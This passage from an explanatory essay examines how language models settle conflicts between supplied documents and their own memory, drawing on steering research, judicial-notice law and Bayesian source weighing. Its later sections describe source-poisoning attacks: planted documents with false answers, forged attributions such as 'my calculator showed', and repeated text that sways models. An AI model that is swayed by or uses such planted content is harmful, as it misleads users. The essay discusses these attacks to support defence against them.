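A positive *α* moves the model toward its memory, and a negative one toward the source. For passages with swapped names, the table shows the percentage of replies that contained only the answer in question. The other replies contained the competing answer, both answers or neither.

| Model | Remembered answer, before and after steering toward memory | Document's answer, before and after steering toward the source |
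|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8 | 49.4 → 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 54.6 | 36.7 → 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9 | 52.6 → 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0 | 45.8 → 60.2 |

Steering along this direction can push the model toward either the passage or its memory, but it doesn't fully control the choice. In one example, the passage placed the George V Coast in Africa, and even strong steering toward memory did not bring back the correct answer, Antarctica. Lou and colleagues call the direction a useful control rather than a complete account of how a model selects its knowledge.

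The direction may also partly reflect whether the prompt contains a passage at all. On one set of questions, steering toward memory raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5% when Lou and colleagues calculated the direction from passages that contradicted the model. The share still reached 72.6% when they used passages that agreed with the model, and 74.0% when they used irrelevant ones. Most of the effect therefore appears even without a conflict, though a conflict makes it larger.

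The direction transfers to other tasks, which is the most important finding for practical use. Lou and colleagues calculated it from simple factual conflicts, then applied it to seven harder tests of using retrieved documents, remembering long conversations and following rules. The average scores of all four models rose on all seven tests. Most gains were small. Llama's score rose from 23.7% to 25.8% on questions with ordinary web passages, and from 33.6% to 35.0% on a test of following instructions about format and content. Qwen's score on one conversation test rose much more, from 28.2% to 45.4%.

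Llama's largest gain, from 62% to 82%, came on a test called RGB, whose 100 questions come with deliberately false passages. A model scores a point by repeating the false answer, so the gain is evidence that Llama followed the source more often, not that its answers about the world improved. The paper is also unclear about how the steering worked on the harder tasks. Its method section associates a negative *α* with following the source, but its appendix describes positive values as correcting failures to use the supplied information.

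Steering reduces accuracy even when the source and the model's memory don't conflict. On four sets of questions that a model had answered perfectly without a contradictory passage, steering toward the source reduced accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, and steering toward memory reduced it to between 80.8% and 98.0%. The method requires access to the model's activations, so a business using a closed commercial model cannot apply it, although the model's developer could.

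### When the document is wrong

All these methods make a model follow its documents more closely, but none of them checks whether the documents are right. A model that gets better at keeping to a correct contract will also get better at repeating a forged one. On the RGB score, for example, a model can reach 100% only by getting the facts wrong every time.

Some methods also remove the clues that could expose a bad source. In two-stage extraction, the first call may copy a convincing paragraph from a satirical website and leave out the header that identifies it as satire. With placeholders, the claim that London is the capital of the USA becomes "City A is the capital of Country B", which no longer looks false. Context-aware decoding gives extra weight to whatever the document changed in the model's predictions, so the model may answer with a false statement that it would not otherwise have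 produced.

It therefore matters how easily a developer can switch a method off. Developers can change instructions, separate calls, placeholders, decoding and steering from one request to the next, but a habit learned in training stays until someone retrains the model. An assistant that summarises old medicine leaflets for historians can safely use any of these methods. If a patient asks the same assistant how much to take, a method that succeeds in keeping it to the leaflets will make it more likely to give the outdated dose.

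## What may be assumed without a source: the rules of judicial notice

Even a model told to reason only from a document needs some outside knowledge. Suppose a supply contract makes a payment due on 31 January 2021, or on the next working day if that date falls on a weekend. The date was a Sunday, but the contract doesn't include that fact, so a model using only its text could not work out that the payment was due on Monday. But a model that may add anything it believes isn't really confined to the contract, so it needs a rule about which facts it may add.

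Courts also need a rule for what may be assumed without a source. They limit themselves to the evidence in the record mainly so that each side can answer the evidence against it, but trials would take far too long if the parties had to prove facts as basic as which day of the week a date fell on. Judicial notice is an exception that lets a court accept such facts without evidence.

### The clauses of Rule 201

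Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs judicial notice in American federal courts. Clause (a) limits the rule to "adjudicative" facts, which are the facts of the particular case, such as who did what, when and why.

Under clause (b), a court may notice a fact only if it is "not subject to reasonable dispute" for one of two reasons. The fact may be generally known in the area the trial court serves, as Chicagoans know that their city is on Lake Michigan. Or it may be easy to look up in a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question, such as a calendar. It isn't enough that the judge personally knows the fact.

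Judges can be generous about which sources qualify. In *Trial by Google*, Bellin and Ferguson (2014) warned that courts were already taking judicial notice of facts from websites ranging from Google Maps to Wikipedia, often with little explanation.

Under clause (c), a judge may take notice unprompted, and must take it if a party asks and supplies the necessary information. Clause (d) allows this at any stage, including on appeal. Clause (e) entitles each party to be heard on whether the court should notice the fact and what exactly the fact is. If the judge has already noticed it without warning, a party can still ask for a hearing. The committee that drafted the rule thought the hearing important because courts often take judicial notice without recognising that they are doing so. A language model can do the same when it writes a fact from memory into a summary.

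Under clause (f), jurors in a civil case must accept the noticed fact as conclusive, and the drafters intended to bar the other side from offering them evidence against it. In a criminal case, jurors may accept the fact or not. The drafters had wanted it to be conclusive in criminal cases too, reasoning that the right to a jury does not extend to matters beyond reasonable dispute. The House Judiciary Committee disagreed because it thought ordering jurors to accept a fact was contrary to the spirit of a defendant's constitutional right to a jury trial. The criminal rule suits AI better. Nobody gets a hearing before a model adds a fact to its answer, so the reader should be free to reject that fact.

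The drafters relied heavily on the law professor Kenneth Davis, who favoured a looser standard. He wanted courts to take judicial notice whenever it was convenient and the procedure was fair, and to let parties offer evidence against a noticed fact. The drafters kept to clear cases because they considered cross-examination and rebuttal the best way to settle disputes about what the parties did. Davis's approach depends on giving the other side a chance to respond. A model usually can't do that before it answers, so it has good reason to follow the drafters' stricter approach.

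### Legislative facts and background knowledge

Davis introduced the term "adjudicative facts" in 1942 to distinguish them from "legislative facts", which judges use to work out what the law should be. In 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court kept a rule that stopped one spouse from testifying against the other in a criminal trial, reasoning that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. No witness had proved this, and people could certainly dispute it. Davis argued that judge-made law would stop developing if judges could think only about indisputable facts. For this reason, Rule 201 does not apply to legislative facts.

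Under this distinction, a model drafting the online marketplace's policy on who should pay for battery tests can take into account that one make of phone often has bad batteries. But when the model decides whether a particular seller must refund a particular buyer, it should not use that knowledge unless someone has put it in the file.

Rule 201 also does not cover the background knowledge that people need to follow any evidence. The drafters quoted the legal scholar James Thayer, who wrote in 1898 that no step of reasoning is possible without assuming something unproved. Davis gave the example of a witness to a road accident who says "car". Everyone in court understands this to mean an automobile, not a railway carriage, and assumes that it has an engine and four wheels with rubber tires. Nobody could introduce all such knowledge into evidence, and the drafters saw no need for a formal procedure.

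General knowledge that helps someone interpret the evidence is harder to classify. In an Illinois case from 1932, a witness placed a crime at 7956 South Chicago Avenue. The court refused to take notice that this address was in Chicago, so the prosecution had failed to prove which county the crime happened in. In a later case, a witness testifying in Chicago gave the address 8900 South Anthony Avenue. The same court accepted that this address was in Chicago, because people often leave out the city when they give a local address. This time the court used its knowledge of how people speak to interpret the testimony, and did not have to add a fact about the street.

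North Carolina's Supreme Court made a similar distinction about an official table of stopping distances. It had once referred to the table to illustrate why a driver could not have stopped before hitting a child who suddenly appeared in the road. But it disapproved when a trial judge used judicial notice to admit the same table as evidence.

A model doesn't need to state background knowledge that any competent reader would share. But an assumption that looks like background knowledge can settle a disputed point. If a delivery note is dated 3/4/2021, most Americans will read it as 4 March and most British people as 3 April. A model that picks one without saying so has added a fact about the delivery that the note doesn't establish. If the price changed between those dates, that choice also determines who owes money.

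### The dog in the hot car

*Ross v. United States* (D.C. Court of Appeals, 2025) shows that judges can agree on a piece of common knowledge but disagree about what it proves. On 4 September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car in Washington for about an hour and twenty minutes, with all four windows open three to five inches. A passer-by heard barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, took judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout of that day's temperatures, which reached 98°F. He convicted Ross of animal cruelty and said that nobody needed an expert to conclude that she had failed to protect the dog from the weather.

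On 20 February 2025 the appeals court reversed the conviction by two votes to one. The printout established how hot it was outside, but the prosecution had not shown how hot it was inside the car or that Cinnamon had symptoms of overheating. An animal control officer, Aristides Torres, testified that the dog "looked fine". Under an earlier decision, the prosecution had to prove that these conditions would make this particular dog suffer, which it argued was common knowledge.

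The majority replied that people may use common sense to draw inferences from evidence but not to replace it. It relied on *Long*, an earlier case about a stolen ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. The court had held that a jury could not assume the car was worth at least $1,000 without evidence of its mileage, maintenance or price, even though it ran and was in decent condition. Similarly, Cinnamon's car seemed to have been in the shade, and its open windows might have kept it cooler.

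To show that common sense can be wrong, the majority cited several websites. According to the Department of Energy, the air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than the air above nearby blacktop. The American Kennel Club said a thick double coat can help keep a dog cool. The majority took no position on whether either claim was accurate, because neither side had been able to test it at trial.

However, it used the Department of Energy's figure to suggest that the inside of the car could have been 73°F. This is quite a stretch, since the figure describes open air under a tree. Even a fact from an excellent source may not support the conclusion that someone draws from it.

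Judge Deahl made a good case in dissent. An appeals court must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the verdict, and he thought the video showed the car facing into the sun with very little shade. Torres had answered more than fifty calls about dogs in cars, and testified that Cinnamon could have died if she had stayed longer. Ross's lawyer had offered nothing to contradict this. The firefighters had freed the dog after roughly 35 minutes, less than halfway through Ross's absence, so her condition then was weak evidence of how she would have been 45 minutes later. The majority answered that Torres had not inspected the car or said how much longer would have been dangerous. The dissent seems more persuasive on the timing.

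Deahl also pointed out that courts cannot avoid using common sense. The cruelty law applied only to animals, for example, but no witness had testified that a dog is an animal. People who decide cases, he wrote, are not "tabula rasa bots whose only inputs are the evidence in the trial record". Even the court in *Long* used common sense when it ordered a conviction for a lesser offence because the car was obviously worth something.

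The majority accepted that a parked car can become hotter than the air outside, depending on how much sun it gets. The judges disagreed about whether this was enough to make up for the missing evidence about Ross's car. A model summarising the case file could assume that parked cars heat up in the sun, but it should not report that Ross's car became dangerously hot.

Both sides also quoted ChatGPT. Deahl asked it whether leaving a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98°F with the windows down a few inches was harmful, and it answered "very harmful". He also asked about the facts of an earlier case, in which a German shepherd was left outside for five hours at 25°F and the court had overturned the conviction. ChatGPT replied that the harm depended on several factors. Both answers matched his own common sense.

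The majority asked ChatGPT what the Dodge in *Long* would have been worth and got an estimate of $3,000 to $5,000. The majority observed that this answer was about as certain as the one about the dog, although the court had found the evidence of the car's value insufficient. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt. The answer was that it probably was, but that certainty depended on factors such as mileage and condition.

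Deahl's question about the dog didn't mention the disputed shade or Torres's remark that Cinnamon looked fine, so it was about a typical dog in a typical hot car. He accepted that ChatGPT is a poor guide to what people commonly know, since it can also name the 41st element in the periodic table. He suggested only that a claim's truth is slight evidence that it is common knowledge, and its falsity much stronger evidence that it isn't.

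### Judges who do their own research

A judge who doubts the evidence can now look up an answer in seconds. The Seventh Circuit's *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015) concerned an Indiana prisoner, Jeffrey Rowe, who took Zantac for acid reflux. The prison served meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. but gave him his pills at 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. Rowe said this left him in pain for hours after eating. William Wolfe, a prison doctor whom Rowe was suing, stated that the timing of the pills made no difference. Rowe had no lawyer or medical expert, and the trial judge declined to appoint either. The judge then ruled against him without a trial.

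The appeals court revived this claim. Judge Richard Posner's majority opinion cited the manufacturer's website and the Mayo Clinic's, which advised taking the pill 30 to 60 minutes before a meal to prevent symptoms. Posner distinguished this research from looking up either general background or facts that a court can notice, such as when it got dark on a particular night. He placed information from reputable medical websites somewhere between those facts and facts that the parties must prove.

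Posner stressed that he was not taking judicial notice of the medical advice. He used it only to confirm that there was a real dispute to resolve at trial, where the prison staff could rebut it. He argued that contests work best when the two sides are roughly equal, and Rowe faced both a private law firm and the state attorney general. Judge Rovner agreed with the result but thought that Rowe's own account of his pain was enough without the websites.

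Judge David Hamilton objected that Posner had invented a new category of evidence. In Hamilton's view, a court may rely on a fact only if the parties present it or it meets the strict standard for judicial notice, and coming close to that standard is not enough. Wolfe had never had a chance to respond to the websites. Hamilton argued that if judges could add material, no record would ever be closed, and the parties would have to prepare for anything a judge might find.

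He also read the medical advice differently. For patients with Rowe's condition, he found, the Mayo Clinic recommended the same pill twice a day without mentioning meals, which was consistent with Wolfe's opinion. Eight of the court's judges later split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit*, so Posner's decision stood. (Hamilton himself was one of the four who wanted a rehearing.)

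Hamilton's reading gives a model good reason not to treat remembered medical advice as settled. But a model can still follow Posner and use outside knowledge to recognise that a claim needs more evidence. If the marketplace's model remembers that a make of phone has bad batteries, it could ask for a second battery test without counting its memory against the seller. Even this limited use had a serious effect in court, where it kept a lawsuit going, but asking for another test is usually a much smaller burden.

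The American Bar Association, the main national organisation of American lawyers, took a stricter position in its Formal Opinion 478 of 2017. The opinion interprets a model code of conduct that forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case independently, except for facts they may judicially notice. One reason for the opinion, according to the American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018), is that information on the web may be short-lived, biased or false. The opinion is only advisory, but Liou and Tran (2019), in *Internet (Re)Search by Judges, Jurors, and Lawyers*, list three courts that had cited it with approval.

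The ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* describes the opinion's example of a worker who sues a restaurant for overtime pay. The restaurant's lawyer argues that the worker could not have exceeded 40 hours a week because the restaurant has limited opening hours. The judge is sceptical, goes online and finds that it is open 15 hours a day, seven days a week, a total of 105 hours. The search was still improper because the opening hours were central to the claim, and the judge should have asked both sides for evidence. The website may also show current hours rather than those from when the worker was employed there.

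In another of the opinion's examples, it is also improper for a judge's clerk to summarise articles on fire investigation when witnesses disagree about what caused a fire. McGuireWoods' *ABA-478*, a law firm's summary, quotes the opinion as forbidding "even general subject-area research" if the judge uses it to decide an important fact. A judge can obey this by not reading the articles, but a model may already have learned their contents in training, so the marketplace can only restrict how the model uses them.

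Opinion 478 also goes further than Rule 201 on warning the parties. The rule gives them a hearing if they ask for one, even after the judge has taken judicial notice of the fact. The retired judge McKoski explains in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* that the opinion tells judges to inform the parties first and let them respond.

### Judges who ask a model

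In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) give *Ross* as an example of judges asking a language model about common knowledge. They compare asking a model how people ordinarily use a word such as "landscaping" to opening a dictionary. They say the judge should disclose the tool, the question, and how much weight the answer was given, so that the losing side can challenge it on appeal.

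Arbel and Hoffman are stricter when a judge gives a model the parties' contract and asks what a missing term would have been. In effect, the judge has commissioned an expert report that neither side can cross-examine. The judge should therefore tell the parties beforehand and give them the model's name, version, prompt and settings, or have a neutral expert do the work. Arbel and Hoffman support this by citing the right to a hearing in Rule 201. They do not recommend letting a model draft the decision.

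Questions about common knowledge could belong in either group. Asking whether parked cars get hot in summer is general enough to resemble a dictionary search. If the judge adds the temperature, the open windows and the length of time from the case file, the answer becomes evidence about whether Ross committed a crime, and the parties should be able to respond to it.

### A test for facts that a model may add

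These rules suggest that a model working from a closed record should add a fact from memory only if the fact is beyond reasonable dispute, the reader can easily check it, and it has not changed since the model's training. The fact also must not be the point that people disagree about or that the sources are supposed to establish. Ordinary background knowledge doesn't need to pass this test.

This is stricter than Rule 201 in several ways. A court can notice a generally known fact without looking it up, but a model's impression of what people generally know comes from its training text, so the reader should be able to check it. A model's stored knowledge, unlike a judge's, also stops at a training cutoff. Finally, a court may notice an indisputable fact even if it decides the whole case, but a model should be more careful because it has usually not heard from the people who would be affected.

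| Fact | Beyond reasonable dispute? | Easy to check? | Unchanged since training? | Separate from the point at issue? | May the model add it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2021 was a Sunday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 98°F is about 37°C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The right dose of a medicine for a patient | Often not | Only partly | Perhaps not | Usually not | No |
| Who holds a public office today | Usually | Yes | Perhaps not | Usually | Only from a current source |
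| What a particular used car is worth | No | Only partly | No | Not in a dispute about its value | No |

A model may assume the weekday without a source, even though it changes when the payment is due, because nobody can seriously disagree about the calendar. The model can still miscalculate a weekday, so it should use calendar software if it has any. Whether the following Monday was a public holiday is less straightforward, because holidays differ from place to place and the model would need to know which country's working days the contract means.

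Unit conversions are equally safe as long as the units are clear. If the contract is for 10,000 gallons of solvent, the amount is about 37,900 litres if the gallons are American and 45,500 if they are British. Choosing between them means interpreting the contract, and a buyer who received the smaller amount might well dispute that interpretation. The model should give both figures or ask which gallon the contract means.

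A dose fails the test for judicial notice partly because it depends on the patient's age, condition and other medicines. In *Rowe*, even judges reading the same reputable websites disagreed about which instructions applied. Advice about a drug can also change completely. In April 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to withdraw all products containing ranitidine, the active ingredient of Rowe's Zantac. If a leaflet does not state the dose, a model summarising it should say that the dose is missing and not supply one. The model should still warn someone who is about to take a dangerous amount.

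Whether a model can name an officeholder without a source depends on the date. If a summary mentions the prime minister at the time the UK left the EU, the model can safely add that this was Boris Johnson. The current prime minister's name is just as easy to check, but someone else may have taken office since the model was trained, so a model without access to a current source should leave the name out.

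The car's value cannot be assumed without a source because the prosecution in *Long* had to prove it. A model working from that case file could still add that a 2002 car was about ten years old in 2012, or point out that the file contains no mileage or purchase price. These additions would help someone find the missing evidence without supplying the value itself.

### Why confidence is not enough

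Whether a fact is disputable depends on the evidence other people could produce, and a model may not have that evidence. Its confidence is therefore not enough to answer the first of these questions. ChatGPT, for example, had no access to the Dodge's mileage when it gave its estimate.

Models are also better at predicting what is normal than what happened in an unusual case. Arbel and Hoffman removed terms from real contracts and asked people and language models to infer the missing terms. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. They were almost perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed something unusual. Disputes often arise because something unusual has happened, so a model's overall accuracy may be a poor guide to its accuracy in a particular dispute.

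Even well-founded confidence is sometimes mistaken. Suppose 99% of a model's high-confidence claims are correct, and it adds 20 of them to a long summary. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one summary in five would contain at least one false addition. Real models' confidence is not reliably this accurate, as Qian and colleagues found with the economic data.

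Agreement between answers can also be misleading. Deahl had three law clerks put his question about the dog to ChatGPT, and each got an answer that began with "Yes". But all three asked the same system, so their answers were not independent. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Arbel and Hoffman found that their models' errors were strongly correlated, and warn that a panel of models does not provide independent verification.

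They defend the use of models partly by arguing that human judgment varies even more, and that researchers can at least measure a model's uncertainty. Asking the same question in several ways helps measure it. If the answer changes with the wording, as it did for the Dodge, the model should not add the fact. If the answer stays the same, the model may be repeating a mistake, so it still needs to check a calendar, an official register or some other source that doesn't depend on its memory.

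## Choosing between a source and one's own knowledge when both may be used

With an open record, a model may use both its sources and its memory, and when they disagree it has to decide which to believe. Suppose someone writing to the chair of a charity pastes in an online directory entry that lists Brown as the chair, and asks a model to check it. The model remembers the chair as Adams. Probability theory offers a rule for weighing the entry against the memory, but a model can only estimate the numbers that go into it.

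### Weighing the source against the memory

Before reading the entry, the model gives Adams (A) a probability of *p* and Brown (B) a probability of *q*. The directory is right with probability *r* (its reliability), and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to list any of *k* wrong names.

If Adams is the chair, the directory lists Brown only if it has made a mistake (probability 1 − *r*) and the mistake happens to be Brown (one chance in *k*). If Brown is the chair, it lists Brown with probability *r*. Multiplying each by the model's starting probability gives

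odds of A to B = *p*(1 − *r*)/*k* : *q* × *r*.

Suppose the model is 90% sure of Adams and gives Brown 2%, but a directory that is right 90% of the time names Brown. The directory's errors are random and equally likely to name any of ten other trustees. Multiplying the model's confidence in each person by the chance that the directory would name Brown if that person were correct gives 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 10 = 0.009 for Adams and 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 for Brown. Brown is now twice as likely as Adams, so the model should switch to Brown.

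Now suppose that the directory is wrong only when it hasn't been updated, and that Brown was the previous chair. Then *k* is 1, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.018, and the odds are 5:1 in favour of Adams. The odds have changed because a mistaken directory would now list Brown, even though the directory's reliability and the model's confidence are the same as before.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, generalize the rule by replacing 1/*k* with the probability that a mistaken source would give this particular answer. With the numbers above, the break-even point is 20%, so the model should stay with Adams if more than one in five of the directory's mistakes about Adams would be "Brown". A predecessor's name, a namesake, or a date with two digits swapped could easily account for more than that share of a source's mistakes.

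The reliability figure is an estimate. A directory that was right in 9 of 10 checks and one that was right in 900 of 1,000 both score 90%, but one more mistake lowers the first to 82% and hardly changes the second. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that models handle this difference badly. They gave nine open models evidence about a coin, then measured how far new tosses moved the models' estimates. An ideal reasoner would treat 64 earlier tosses as worth 64 new ones. The models treated them as worth 20 to 53 when the prompt listed each toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the range was 58 to 67 with either kind of prompt.

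### Facts that change after training

The model's 90% confidence in Adams applies to the date when its training data ended. If the post changes hands with probability 20% a year, the chance of no change after 18 months is 0.8 to the power of 1.5, or about 72%, so the probability of Adams falls from 0.90 to about 0.64. If the ten other trustees are equally likely to succeed Adams, Brown's probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.04. With a directory whose mistakes are random, the odds of Adams against Brown go from 1:2 to about 1:6.

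This helps a source only if it is newer than the model's knowledge. If Brown is the previous chair and is not coming back, the odds of Adams to Brown stay at 5:1 no matter how much time passes. But a third person may now have the job, and neither the memory nor the directory would show who. The constant 20% is also a simplification. If the charity elects its chair every three years, the date of the last election is much more informative.

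Models tend to get this backwards. Augenstein notes that they resist documents most on facts that change regularly. Some also give an outdated answer even though they have learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on such cases and reports that putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of them. The researchers had identified these cases in advance, and their automatic detector did little better than chance. A developer therefore can't yet apply the fix only where it is needed, but could try stating the date in every prompt.

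### Planted and copied errors

The rule treats a source's mistakes as accidents, but someone may have planted Brown's name deliberately. The page would then list Brown whoever the chair was, so it would be no evidence, and the odds would return to the model's initial 45:1 in favour of Adams. Even a small chance of planting matters. If 5% of entries like this one are plants, the probability of seeing Brown when Adams is the chair rises from 1% to about 6%, and the odds in favour of Adams go from 1:2 to about 3:1.

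*DRNOISE* (2026) tests AI agents that search for answers by taking a collection of documents and adding one that states a false answer outright. The records that establish the true answer remain, but none states it directly, so the agent has to combine several. A planted document can therefore have the advantage of being the only one that seems to answer the question.

An attacker can also imitate a trustworthy source. Kawada and Kellis gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and all nine adopted them more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is". Anyone can type the first phrase, and a model reading only the text cannot verify where a figure came from. Kawada and Kellis therefore suggest having software outside the prompt check a cryptographic tag on the tool's output.

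A source that copies another adds no new evidence. In the case where Brown was the previous chair, one directory left the odds at 5:1 for Adams. A second directory of the same kind would change them to 5:9, in Brown's favor, if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If it had copied the first, the odds should stay at 5:1. Even without copying, two directories that both update once a year would often be wrong together.

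*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) offers a practical test that groups documents by "evidence root", the reporting, measurement or dataset they ultimately rely on. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on the same press release count as one root, and an answer passes only if its cited documents have at least two roots between them.

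Repetition easily misleads models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people and things. Most models preferred a table from a government agency or newspaper to one from a private person or social media user. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured it over the government's, although both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, so the models were responding mainly to the repeated text. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

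Kawada and Kellis found that their models largely discounted an identical repeat of a tool's message, so the effect of repetition may depend on the task. Grouping copies before the model reads them would be safest, though reworded copies are hard to find.

### How models compare with the rule

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran an early test of how models weigh documents against memory. They prepared 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, sports records and news, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied doses by between 0.1 and 10, moved dates by up to a century, and changed "Simferopol" in one document to "Sevastopol" and then to "Simpsonsopolis".

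Wu and colleagues tested six models and examined more closely how some of them chose. Those models' choices shifted in the direction set by the rule. They followed a document less often when its value was further from their own answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, whose probabilities the researchers could read, also followed it less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. For each additional 10 percentage points of probability, the rate at which they followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

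In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time when the document was wrong and the model had been right, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. GPT-4o may still have weighed the evidence sensibly, because a model that rightly trusts a reliable source will sometimes abandon a correct answer. The researchers also put far more errors in their documents than a model would normally meet.

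The choice can be hard. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave that correct figure, and to 45 mg when an altered document gave 45. It kept its answer of 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300. The model could reject a figure far from its own, but it had little basis for telling the correct 30 from the incorrect 45.

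Wu and colleagues also tested a correction in which the model answers once with the document and once without it, and software keeps the answer to which the model gave the higher probability. Answers based on a document nearly always had high probabilities, so comparing how each answer's probability ranked among answers of the same type (with or without a document) worked better. In cases where the document or the model's memory was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of cases in which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while the share in which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

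*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) compares fixed rules of this kind with letting the model decide by reasoning. In one version, the model answers once from memory and once from the document, then checks the document against the facts that support its answer from memory.

The developer's instructions also affect whether a model follows a source or its own knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one statement in a document to support a wrong answer, and looked at questions that each model had answered correctly without it. Models switched to the wrong answer more often when told to prioritize documents than when told they could use their own knowledge, with an average difference of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points across three sets of questions. A developer who wants a model to weigh both should therefore avoid the common instruction to put the documents first.

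Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, using questions with four options, so a mistaken source could give any of three wrong answers. According to the formula, a suggestion from a source with accuracy *r* should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). At 25% accuracy, which is guessing, this equals 1, so the suggestion should have no effect.

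Guo and colleagues tested models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have made its suggestion 361 times as influential, but it became only about four times as influential for a Qwen model and 1.5 times for a Gemma model. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as never right. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by about half, and one from the user's dog raised them at least sevenfold. Larger models, which the study did not test, may do better.

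Kawada and Kellis found a second departure from the rule, in larger models as well as small ones. The rule multiplies the model's starting odds by the strength of the source. In arithmetic, the nine models gave their starting odds only 0.20 to 0.65 of the proper weight on a logarithmic scale. At a weight of 0.5, odds of 45:1 count as the square root of 45, or about 6.7:1. With the outdated directory, the same weight would move the model from 5:1 for Adams to about 3:4, and it would wrongly switch to Brown. The weight was lower still when the answer appeared to come from a tool rather than the user.

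The models Guo and colleagues tested gave their starting odds nearly full weight. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Guo and colleagues let their models reason at length before answering, so the low weight may not be a general feature of language models.

Kawada and Kellis also show why a developer can't solve the problem by giving each source a fixed level of trust, since the same source can help a model with one question and mislead it on another. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised their success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, but on problems they always solved, the same kind of answer cut it from 100% to 41%.

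Checking a source's answer doesn't help if the model then ignores the result. In logic puzzles where a proposed solution is easy to check, most of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the wrong solutions when checking was their only task. When they had to solve the puzzle themselves, they adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. It may therefore be better to run the check as a separate call and let software discard whatever fails.

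### When the sources disagree with each other

A model may also face several documents that contradict one another. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected 5,781 such cases in a dataset called ContextConflict and tested seven models released in 2025 or earlier. They sorted the conflicts into six kinds, three that have a single correct answer and three that call for a summary that covers everything.

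| Kind of conflict | Example | What a good answer does | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Articles place a researcher at different universities in different decades | Works out which one applied in the year asked about | 68.0% (GPT-5) |
| Misinformation | One passage correctly reports that a drug reduces lung scarring in mice, and two false ones deny it | Identifies the true claim | 61.5% (GPT-5) |
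| Inferential | Two lines of reasoning reach different diagnoses, and one contains a mistake | Follows the sound reasoning | 44.3% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) |
| Granularity | One diagnosis names a syndrome and another names a specific infection that causes it | Explains that both can be right | Not applicable |
| Perspective | Studies and surveys point for and against a longer school day | Sets out both sides | Not applicable |
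| Ambiguity | One Peter Cusack is a musician and another played rugby league | Covers both people | Not applicable |

A majority vote would give the wrong answer in the mouse example. The two articles in the temporal example don't really contradict each other, and the model only has to match each to its date.

For the three kinds of case that call for a summary, Yang and colleagues estimated how much each passage contributed to the model's answer. All seven models relied most on the first passage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage contributed 69% in the ambiguity cases, where an equal share would have been about a third. It contributed 38% in the granularity cases and 35% in the perspective cases, where equal shares would have been around a fifth. When the passages were shuffled, whichever came first still contributed the most.

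Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by steering the model's internal activity toward the average of what each passage produced on its own. Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%.

Under the rule, the order of independent sources should make no difference, but some models favour the earlier source and others the later. Kawada and Kellis found that the later of two messages had more influence in arithmetic, and Llama 2 7B favoured the later passage in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Developers can't assume which position their own model will favour, so they should test it with the same documents in different orders.

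*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a user and a document disagreed, models that changed their answer usually adopted the claim from whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, rather than simply siding with the user. That is reasonable if the prompt's description of the sources is accurate, but an attacker may have written that description.

### Searching again, asking or reporting both

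A model can look for another source before choosing. At odds of 1:2, Brown is the better guess for the charity's chair, but that guess would be wrong about a third of the time. One more independent source of the same quality, with random mistakes, would nearly settle the question. If it also lists Brown, the odds become 1:180, and if it lists Adams, they become 45:1 in Adams's favor. The charity's own website or an official register would be a good place to look.

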